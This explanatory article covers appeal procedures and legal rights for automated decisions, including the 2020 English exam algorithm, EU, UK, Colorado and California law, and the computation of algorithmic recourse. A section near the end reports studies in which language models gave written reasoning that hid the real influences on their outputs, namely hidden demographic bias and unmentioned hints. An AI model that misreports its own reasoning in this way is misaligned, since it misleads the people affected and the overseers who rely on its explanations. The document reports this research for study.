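# Appeal and grievance procedures for decisions made by AI systems in organisations

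## What it means to appeal an automated decision

Organisations increasingly use software to decide who gets an interview, a loan, an insurance payment or more work from a delivery app. An appeal is a request that someone review one of these decisions and change it if it is wrong. Courts, tax offices, universities and employers have long had procedures for appealing decisions made by people. Automated decisions are harder to handle this way, partly because few people can tell from a statistical model why it produced a decision, and partly because one fault in the model can affect thousands of decisions before anybody complains. The grades that English school-leavers received in 2020 are a well-documented example.

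### The English exam grades of 2020

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students. Williamson directed it to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, according to the education department's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

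For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got and a ranking of all the students the school had entered. The algorithm relied mainly on the ranking. As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, it predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order. If it predicted two A grades for a large class, the student ranked third would get a B, even if the teachers thought the top five all deserved an A. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years as well, the teachers' grades carried more weight.

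Ofqual adjusted the grades because the teachers' judgements alone would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7% (Whittaker, 2020, *A-level results 2020*). The algorithm held the share to 27.6% by lowering 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raising about 2%. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, the predictions fell within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a one-grade error can still decide whether a student gets a university place.

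Students could not appeal to the exam board directly; their school had to appeal for them. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) allowed appeals over wrong data or procedural mistakes, but not over the "operation or outcome" of the model. Of those who answered the consultation question on this ban, 46% opposed it and 26% supported it. Ofqual argued that such appeals would be unfair to everyone else. It compared the model to the grade boundaries of a normal year, which nobody may appeal, and it could not think of any evidence that would be available to every school. Inspection reports cover a whole school and give little information about any one subject, and many schools do not use standardised aptitude tests. Ofqual accepted that some classes would have done better than the model predicted, but it had no way to identify them.

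The teachers' grades and rankings could not be appealed either. Nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), moving one student up the ranking would also push others down, and those students would then need their own appeals.

Ofqual loosened the ban somewhat. Tes (2020) reported that schools could also appeal if past students were a poor guide to that year's, for example because a boys' school had started admitting girls, or because unusually able students fell outside the school's normal pattern. The critics' complaint, reported by the University of Melbourne (2021), that students had no appeal process at all is therefore overstated. But Ofqual relied heavily on this narrow exception. Its chair, Taylor (2020), wrote in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education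 Select Committee* that it had worried beforehand about bright students in schools with weak past results. The problem affected roughly 0.2% of grades, and Ofqual could not tell in advance which of them deserved changing, so it left that to appeals. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, later criticised this reliance, finding in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that the exam regulators had done little human checking of individual results before release.

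A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August 2020. By Saturday the government had promised schools free appeals (Department for Education, *Reassurance for schools and students on result appeals*, 2020). On Monday it abandoned the algorithm, and students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, conceded that the unfairness was more than an appeals process could reasonably resolve (Department for Education, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, 2020). Ofqual had designed appeals to catch rare anomalies, but students objected to the method itself. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair at the time, came to think that even a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, because students had no chance to affect their own results.

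### Appeals, grievances and recourse

An *adverse decision* is one that refuses, ends or reduces something a person wants or has, such as a decision to lower a grade or refuse a car loan. The *decision subject* is the person the decision concerns, such as a job applicant whose CV a screening program scores. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or guide decisions, whether or not it built the system. For example, a supermarket that rents hiring software from a vendor is the deployer.

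An *appeal* here is a decision subject's challenge to a particular decision. A courier whose account an app has suspended for missed deliveries appeals by asking someone to check those deliveries. A *grievance procedure* is an organisation's standing process for handling complaints more broadly, including complaints about a practice. Warehouse staff might use one to object to scheduling software that keeps changing their shifts overnight, and in unionised workplaces the union can escalate the complaint. Both routes existed in England after the grading algorithm was withdrawn. Under Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020), a school could appeal a grade because of a data error, but a student who suspected a teacher of bias had to complain of malpractice.

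*Contestability* is how effectively people can challenge a system's decisions. An insurer makes its decisions more contestable by including in its refusal letters the reason and a telephone number that somebody answers. Sending the letters from a no-reply address makes the decisions less contestable, and an appeals department adds very little if nobody can reach it.

*Algorithmic recourse* is a computed set of changes that a person could make to get a better decision from the same system. For example, a lender's website might calculate that an applicant would qualify after paying off £1,500 of card debt. People easily confuse recourse with an appeal, in which the person argues that the system may be wrong, because both follow a refusal and seek an approval. The lender's advice is useful if the applicant owes the debt. But if the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, the applicant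 has nothing to pay off and needs the record corrected.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes this distinction from Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who observed that recourse in the narrow sense assumes the decision was correct. The paper treats contestability as broader than either idea, because it also requires a way to make the challenge and a process for reviewing it. The English students could sit exams in the autumn, which was something like recourse, though no computer worked it out for them. A better autumn result would have replaced the summer grade for future purposes without anyone admitting that the summer grade was wrong. Taylor wrote that many students had effectively lost this option, because schools stayed closed for longer than planned and nobody had made sure that late candidates could still take up their university places.

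### The six steps of an appeal

An appeal that does its whole job has six steps: notice, filing, review, remedy, record and change to the system.

Notice means that the deployer tells the decision subject that it has made a decision, why it reached that decision and how to contest it. This gives the person something to dispute. The University of Melbourne recounts that teachers in Houston lacked this when they challenged the use of a performance algorithm to end their contracts. The company behind the algorithm treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers could not check how it had arrived at their scores.

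A disagreement becomes a case when the decision subject files an appeal that identifies the decision, says what is wrong with it and gives the reviewer any available evidence. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed after a platform moderated their content. Many of them struggled. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users never got a reply.

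A reviewer tests the claim against the evidence and reaches a finding. People regard an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, according to older psychological research cited in *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020). Ofqual nevertheless let exam boards use staff who had worked on the original grades, so that the boards could correct obvious errors quickly. The finding should include the cause of any error as well as the verdict, because the remedy depends on the cause.

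The remedy puts the finding into effect through a new decision, a restored account or compensation. A successful appeal can threaten to leave someone else worse off, as with the school rankings. Ofqual therefore forbade exam boards to lower any other student's grade because of an appeal.

After the remedy, the organisation keeps a record of what the system decided, what it should have decided and why the two differed, in a form that lets someone count similar cases. One overturned courier suspension may be a fluke, but forty from the same underground car park suggest that the app loses its location signal there. The people who run the system receive this information and can then change the data, the rule or the model. They can also look for people who were harmed by the same fault but never appealed.

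Nothing forces an organisation to take these last steps. For four years the Australian government ran an automated system, known as robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people demands for repayment. Lyons and colleagues describe how a tribunal overturned some of these debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, and how the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. By then some people had won their appeals, but many others had never contested the demand.

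### The grounds on which a decision can be wrong

The simplest ground for appeal is that the data is wrong. For example, a credit file may list somebody else's default, and one document can settle the matter. Another ground is that the data is right but the deployer misapplied its own rule, as when a benefits office counts a one-off payment as monthly income. To appeal on this ground, the appellant needs to know what the rule is.

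Appeals are harder when the deployer applies the rule as it intended but the rule itself is bad. For example, a hiring model that marks down every gap in a CV will mark down many people who have cared for children. A single rejected applicant can seldom prove this discrimination, because it shows up only when someone compares many decisions. The University of Melbourne asks on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm did what its makers programmed it to do.

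A rule that is reasonable for most people can be wrong in a particular case because of circumstances the system doesn't account for. For example, a courier may be late because the police closed a road, but the app has no field for reporting this. In such cases, the appellant has to provide new facts, and the reviewer needs the authority to act on them.

Finally, the organisation may have had no authority to use the system, or to use it as it did. Under Australian law the government had to prove that a welfare debt existed, but in the robodebt scheme it sent letters pressing people to prove that the debt did not exist. Correcting the arithmetic in one letter would not have fixed that fault.

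Ofqual's procedure allowed appeals on the grounds that the data were wrong or the procedure had been misapplied. It allowed appeals based on unusual circumstances only in narrow cases, and it did not allow challenges to the model itself. The grounds it allowed most freely are also the easiest to check and the least likely to require changes to the system. Any organisation that writes the appeal rules for a system it deploys will have the same incentive to favour such grounds.

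### What a procedure has to settle

The study by Lyons and colleagues gives the fullest list of the choices involved. In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI ethics with eight voluntary principles. Under one of these, contestability, people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. More than 130 organisations and individuals sent written submissions, and 116 agreed to publication. Lyons read these 116, searched them for words such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", and found at least one such word in 65. Lyons then coded the relevant passages and grouped the codes into themes, without a scheme fixed in advance.

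This evidence consists of opinions, mostly from universities and companies, so it cannot show that any procedure works. According to the study, the people most likely to suffer from automated decisions were poorly represented in the submissions. The study is useful for the disagreements it collected, which fall under four questions that someone has to answer before the first appeal arrives.

One issue is what people can contest. Most submissions wanted to cover decisions with a significant impact, but a consumer research body asked who would decide what counts as significant. Several wanted to cover the algorithm's design and training data as well as its use and output, or to include the part that human staff play in the decision.

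Appeal procedures also differ in who may bring a challenge. Some people lack the time, money or knowledge to do it alone, so several submissions proposed class actions, or appeals that a lawyer or public body brings on someone's behalf. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria proposed also allowing challenges from people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Ofqual accepted appeals only from schools, but it required each school to let students challenge a refusal to appeal for them, since a school might be reluctant to question a result it had helped to produce.

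Someone has to answer for an automated decision, and with AI the candidates include the deployer, the developer and the designer. One group of academics proposed holding responsible whoever has the power to fix the problem or pay for it. England's exam appeals did poorly by that standard because they went to exam boards, which had to apply a model Ofqual had decided on, in pursuit of an aim the education secretary had set.

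The remaining choice is the kind of review. The deployer can reverse its own decision quickly, though Adobe warned that running reviews could burden small firms. An ombudsman, regulator or court is more independent, but courts are slow and expensive. Most submissions assumed that the procedures for human decisions would carry over, and some insisted on a human reviewer. Lyons and colleagues are less sure, because those procedures were developed to catch human mistakes and human reviewers may not keep pace with a system that makes decisions in bulk. It is also unclear what the reviewer should examine. Checking the input data is fairly straightforward, but a deployer also has to decide whether the reviewer should test how the algorithm works or make the whole decision afresh, and what rules would govern a fresh decision.

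## When the law requires notice, reasons and an appeal

In August 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported Ofqual's position that its grading model made no automated decisions in the legal sense, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. The law then in force gave people a right to contest a decision only if a machine had made it alone, so on Ofqual's reading the students had no such right.

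Most laws on automated decisions impose duties towards the decision subject only when a deployer crosses a threshold. The deployer may then have to give notice, explain the decision and offer a review, but few laws impose all of these duties in full.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest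 the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

The organisation must also tell people that it makes such decisions, both when it collects their data and when they ask. It must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this requires, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has now settled part of the dispute.

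In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it were not, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Having a loan officer who simply follows the score therefore does not take the case outside Article 22.

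The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling (C-203/22) of February 2025 addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different to change the decision.

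The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person took part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article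 86 doesn't include a right to a review, so a rejected job applicant could get an explanation under it but have nobody to appeal to.

The act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may leave significant decisions to a machine. An organisation could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The right to contest the decision would remain.

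### The United Kingdom

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 in February 2026 and let organisations make significant decisions by machine on most lawful grounds. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

In return, the safeguards now apply whatever the ground for the decision. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, and ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation.

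Under this wording, Ofqual's students would have had a better argument than in 2020, though they might still have lost. Teachers supplied the rankings, but people checked few of the individual results before release. The students could at least have asked a court whether someone who supplies an input has taken a meaningful part in the decision.

### Colorado

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but federal law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit and lets people dispute errors in their credit files. Colorado has extended similar duties to many other kinds of decision.

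The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. The act covers a tool if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if the tool doesn't make the decision itself.

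A deployer must give notice before it uses such a tool, and a prominent link or public posting is enough. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. The deployer must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and must explain the rights that follow.

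One of these is a right to correct personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate. It doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant can correct a record of an eviction that never happened, but cannot use this right to dispute a score that is based on accurate data and rates them a risky tenant. The other is an opportunity to have a human review and reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A deployer could use that phrase to argue that it cannot afford to review every rejection.

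The act's exemptions are wide. It excludes content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a customer whose bank closes an account because a model flagged possible fraud may have no rights under it. Its employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. They therefore probably exclude a courier working as an independent contractor, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive covers such workers. Health-care organisations under federal privacy law are largely exempt except as employers, and insurers that fall under a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant. Small businesses and nonprofits, however, have the same duties as large companies (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

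People subject to a decision cannot sue under the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it can be fixed. Deployers that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one full-time post. Anyone who thinks a deployer has ignored their request can complain to the attorney general, but on that budget few complaints are likely to lead to a case.

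A court order bars even that enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a lawsuit over the 2024 law that the act replaces. Elon Musk's company xAI filed the suit in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

### The presumption that a score mattered

An employer can easily argue that a recruiter glanced at a score and then decided independently, and the rejected applicant has no way to know whether that is true. The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, address this by shifting the burden of proof.

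*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the tool's output also helps.

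The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption. The presumption determines only whether the act covers the decision, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

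Once the act applies, the rules give the deployer 15 days to answer a request for more information. They also require it to acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

The earlier August draft of the presumption was narrower because, according to the law firm Seyfarth's summary, it also required the output to be consistent with the final decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to this condition on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that a trained reviewer who reached the same answer as the tool on independent grounds would trigger the presumption. The rule would therefore penalise accurate tools and make human review seem pointless, according to the Chamber, which wanted a narrower test based on the reviewer's authority and independence.

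The adopted wording that Staney quotes omits the condition, which seems to have made the presumption broader. The presumption now arises when someone sees the score, whether or not they follow it, and disagreement with the tool has become evidence for rebutting it. The Chamber's complaint about incentives is also weaker than it looks, because a deployer can escape the presumption by keeping a record only if its staff review cases independently rather than merely approve the tool's choices.

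### Cost, timetable and trade secrets

Business groups told the attorney general that companies had too little time to prepare. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) warned that companies might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to draft disclosures, connect them to their lending systems, coordinate with outside companies and train reviewers. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months. The securities industry's association, SIFMA (2026), asked for enforcement to begin on 1 January 2028.

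Crenshaw criticised the attorney general's department for publishing no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, argued that the number of decisions, the size of the organisation, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers should all count in deciding whether a human review is commercially reasonable.

Three advocacy groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, anticipated the cost argument in July in their *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They replied that the law exists to protect people from obscure and discriminatory systems, not to make those systems easier for businesses to use, and that the legislature had already weakened it considerably to reduce the burden on companies. If deployers disclose less, they added, the work shifts to the person turned down, who has to prove both that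 a tool was involved and how it affected the decision.

This reply addresses who should bear the cost but not how large it is, and neither side gave a figure. The start date stayed at 1 January 2027. According to Crenshaw, the department offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, a promise that would not bind it later. The court order in the xAI case has in practice given businesses some of the extra time they wanted.

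The dispute over trade secrets matters more for appeals because it concerns what the person affected by a decision gets to see. The October draft would have let people obtain the score, rank or prediction a tool produced about them. Crenshaw objected that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, and proposed disclosing only the categories of data behind the scores. The draft also required deployers to name the sources of their data, including individual data brokers and former employers. Crenshaw considered this unworkable for a company that buys data through several intermediaries. NetChoice wanted disclosures to "explain decisions, not expose systems" and suggested that broader demands could violate companies' right to free speech.

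The advocacy groups argued persuasively that people cannot know whether to correct the data a deployer used if they don't know which data it was, and that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none. One person's score reveals little about a model. Somebody could learn more by submitting many applications with small variations, but a deployer can detect or limit that without hiding the score from everyone. Keeping source names secret is even harder to justify, because an applicant whose file contains another person's criminal record needs to know which broker supplied it.

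Colorado's act partly favours business by letting deployers withhold trade secrets, provided they tell the person that they have withheld something. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an outside authority examines the disputed information and decides, whereas in Colorado the deployer makes the first judgement and the applicant cannot sue to challenge it. After the October hearing, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but warned that they left deployers several ways to avoid responsibility.

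### California

California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that have revenue of roughly $28 million a year, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The technology must also replace human decision-making, or come close to it. According to the National Law Review, critics of the draft rules complained that the state privacy agency's definition could include spreadsheets and calculators. The final version excludes any decision in which a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. California's rules would therefore probably not cover the hiring manager in Colorado's example, who interviews everyone and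 also looks at the scores, whereas Colorado's law would apply unless the manager produced evidence that it shouldn't.

California requires businesses to give people more information before the decision. At or before the time it collects the data, a business must explain what the technology does, what kinds of personal information affect the output, and how the business would make the decision for someone who opts out. After the decision, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

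A business must normally let people opt out of the automated process unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Someone with an unusual work history might prefer to opt out before a model rejects them, while an appeal is useful to a person who had no reason to distrust the system until it went wrong. The business chooses which to offer, and an appeal is likely to be cheaper if few people use it. A business that uses a tool only to assess applicants' ability to do a job or a course may not have to offer either, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

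California's legislature has also tried to regulate dismissals directly. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with another bill, SB 947.

### The case for an individual right to contest

Colorado's abandoned 2024 law put more weight on supervising the system as a whole. It would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess their tools for discrimination. The 2026 act dropped these duties and kept the individual rights to notice, correction and review. Some legal scholars would argue that it should have kept the duties instead.

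Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that individual rights to an explanation can create a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time and expertise to use these rights, which therefore give an appearance of control while the system continues as before. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubted that people should demand a human decision-maker and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. On this view, regulators should require testing, audits and impact assessments, which also protect people who never complain. The robodebt scheme supports the argument, since individual victories at the tribunal didn't stop the government from sending more demands.

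Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) responded to the American preference for system-wide regulation by arguing that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. It drew on the legal tradition of due process, which is partly about accuracy. An applicant can point out that their file contains a stranger's debt, which an audit showing that the lending model is right 97% of the time would not reveal. Due process is also a matter of respect, because people should have a chance to answer a decision that seriously affects their lives, even if their answer changes nothing.

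Kaminski and Urban also describe two choices in designing a right to contest decisions. The right can consist of precise rules, such as a 45-day deadline, or a general standard that leaves the details to the organisation. It can be purely procedural, or it can also give people substantive rights that determine when they should win. Article 22 of the GDPR is a general, procedural standard. It lets a person "contest" a decision but sets no deadline, form or grounds. Colorado's new rules are more precise about deadlines but don't define when a deployer must reverse a decision. By contrast, the US law on credit-card billing errors lists what counts as an error and requires the card issuer to correct it.

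Audits are better than appeals at finding a bad rule that affects thousands of people, but worse at finding a factual error that affects one person. The critics' strongest point is that an individual right does little for someone who cannot tell that anything went wrong.

### Whether adequate reasons reveal a wrong decision

A deployer can give reasons that satisfy the law and still leave the person unable to spot an error. The official commentary on the federal credit rules allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. Someone who has lived at the same address for nine years would not learn from this that the lender's file shows nine months.

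The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) had the same weakness. Deployers would have had to give reasons more specific than a reference to "internal standards", but could have said only that the decision rested on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment". The draft was stricter about scores. A landlord who demanded a larger deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage would have had to disclose the risk score, such as 82 out of 100, and identify the rental history and credit score behind it.

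Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, explained the difference between a topic and a reason in a comment on the October draft, *Making review rights usable* (2026), published on the website Contestability. A rejection letter that gives only a topic, such as "employment information", leaves the applicant with nothing to investigate. If the employer instead wrote that it had recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could check the record, ask whether the employer had applied its criterion properly, or dispute the employer's inferences.

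A letter like Thornhill's lets an applicant see from the recorded figure whether the data was wrong, and from the threshold whether the rule was misapplied. It helps less if the applicant objects to the rule itself, such as a penalty for career gaps, because none of these laws gives an applicant the data about other people that would show discrimination.

A counterfactual explanation can also leave an error hidden. If a lender tells a man that he would have qualified with less card debt, and he has no credit cards, he knows that the file is wrong. But the lender could truthfully have told him instead that an extra £4,000 of income would have changed the result. That is also a counterfactual explanation, but he might look for a better job and never discover the false debt. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling accepts this type of explanation without requiring the company to choose the version most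 likely to expose an error.

All of this assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. After a complex model has produced its answer, deployers often use a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues found that different methods gave different explanations of the same decision, as did different settings of one method. There is usually no independent fact to show which explanation is correct. A deployer can therefore choose the one that makes its decision look most reasonable, and the person affected has no way to tell.

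Language models introduce a further problem, because they can write fluent reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several models on hiring decisions, using CVs with names that suggested different races and genders. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. A rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have read about skills and experience and seen no grounds for an appeal.

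In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These were quiz questions, and later models may behave differently, but a deployer that copies a model's reasoning into a refusal letter cannot be sure it is giving the real reason for the decision.

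Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that a deployer would have failed to comply with Colorado's August draft if it could not explain how a tool had influenced a decision. Such a rule discourages deployers from buying tools they don't understand, but it also rewards them for giving an explanation, even an inaccurate one. It is safer for a refusal letter to state the recorded data and the cut-offs the deployer applied, because the applicant or a reviewer can check them against documents. None of the laws in the table below clearly requires a deployer to provide both the data and the cut-offs in every case.

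| Law | What triggers it | What the person must learn | Review on offer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which others draw strongly | That the organisation makes such decisions; the logic and consequences | Human intervention and a right to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | A law that authorises the decision sets its own safeguards |
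| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | None | Critical infrastructure; cases that other EU law covers; delay proposed to December 2027 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Ministers can define meaningful involvement |
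| Colorado: SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that a tool materially influenced | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; further details on request | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable | Fraud prevention, content moderation, much of health care and insurance; no private lawsuits; enforcement on hold |
| California: privacy rules | A significant decision in which technology replaces human judgement | How the system works, beforehand; how it handled their data, on request | An opt-out or a human appeal | Smaller businesses; some admission and hiring tools |

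## How algorithmic recourse is computed

Suppose a lender scores loan applications by the following rule and approves anyone who reaches 9:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) + 3 × years in current job − 4 × missed payments

Algorithmic recourse is the automated search for changes that would reverse a decision. For example, an applicant earns £30,000, started her job a year ago and has missed one payment. She scores 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, so the lender refuses her. She could gain the four points she needs by earning £20,000 more or by staying in her job for another 16 months. Anybody can find these changes by hand when the rule has three inputs, but a real credit model may have dozens.

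### The cheapest change that the model approves

Most methods solve some version of one optimisation problem. Write x for the person's current details, x′ for the changed details, f for the model, and A(x) for the set of details that the person could reach from x. The problem is then:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve and x′ ∈ A(x)

The cost is a number representing the effort of getting from x to x′. In the loan example, x is (3, 1, 1), for income, years in the job and missed payments. The model approves (5, 1, 1), the higher salary, and (3, 2⅓, 1), the longer stay. It also approves (3, 1, 0), because without the missed payment the applicant would score 9. A(x) excludes this option because she cannot undo a missed payment. The option would still matter a great deal in an appeal if the lender's record of the missed payment were wrong.

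Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed an early version that did not require the change to be possible. Writing in the months before the GDPR took effect, they wanted to explain a decision without explaining the inside of the model. They proposed counterfactual explanations, based on the "closest possible world" in which the decision would have been different. They hoped these would help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time.

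Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission-test scores. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. An ordinary squared distance favoured changes to earlier grades because grades have a narrower numerical range than test scores. It also produced values such as −0.4 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The researchers rescaled the inputs and restricted race to those two values, which made the results readable. For two Black students, however, the explanation was that they would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the test and been white. This is good evidence that the model relies on race, but the students cannot act on it.

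### What a person can change, and what it costs

The requirement that x′ lie in A(x) comes from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018). The paper calls a feature, or input to the model, *immutable* if the person cannot change it and *actionable* if they can. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Other constraints rule out impossible values, such as half a credit card.

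Ustun and colleagues worked with linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the loan rule does. They turned the search into an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Commercial software then found the easiest change in under a tenth of a second, or proved that there was none. They solved the problem repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features already found, to produce a list of alternatives for each person. A credit model that refused one person would have approved them if they had raised their latest card payment from nothing to $790, or had a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

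Comparing such options requires a common measure of difficulty. Ustun and colleagues used percentiles, which show how many other people the person would have to overtake. Suppose that a £20,000 rise would move the loan applicant from the 45th to the 80th percentile for income, and 16 more months would move her from the 30th to the 45th for time in a job. The rise scores 35 and the wait scores 15, so the advice is to wait. They also proposed a measure based on the logarithm of the share of people still ahead, which treats progress near the top as harder. On that measure, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile is more than six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

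Percentiles can also show which groups must change most to reverse a refusal. The researchers trained one credit model on a full set of borrowers and another on the same set without anyone under 35, then adjusted both to approve 10% of people. The median young adult refused by the first model had to move at least 14 percentiles on some feature to be approved, compared with 66 for the second model.

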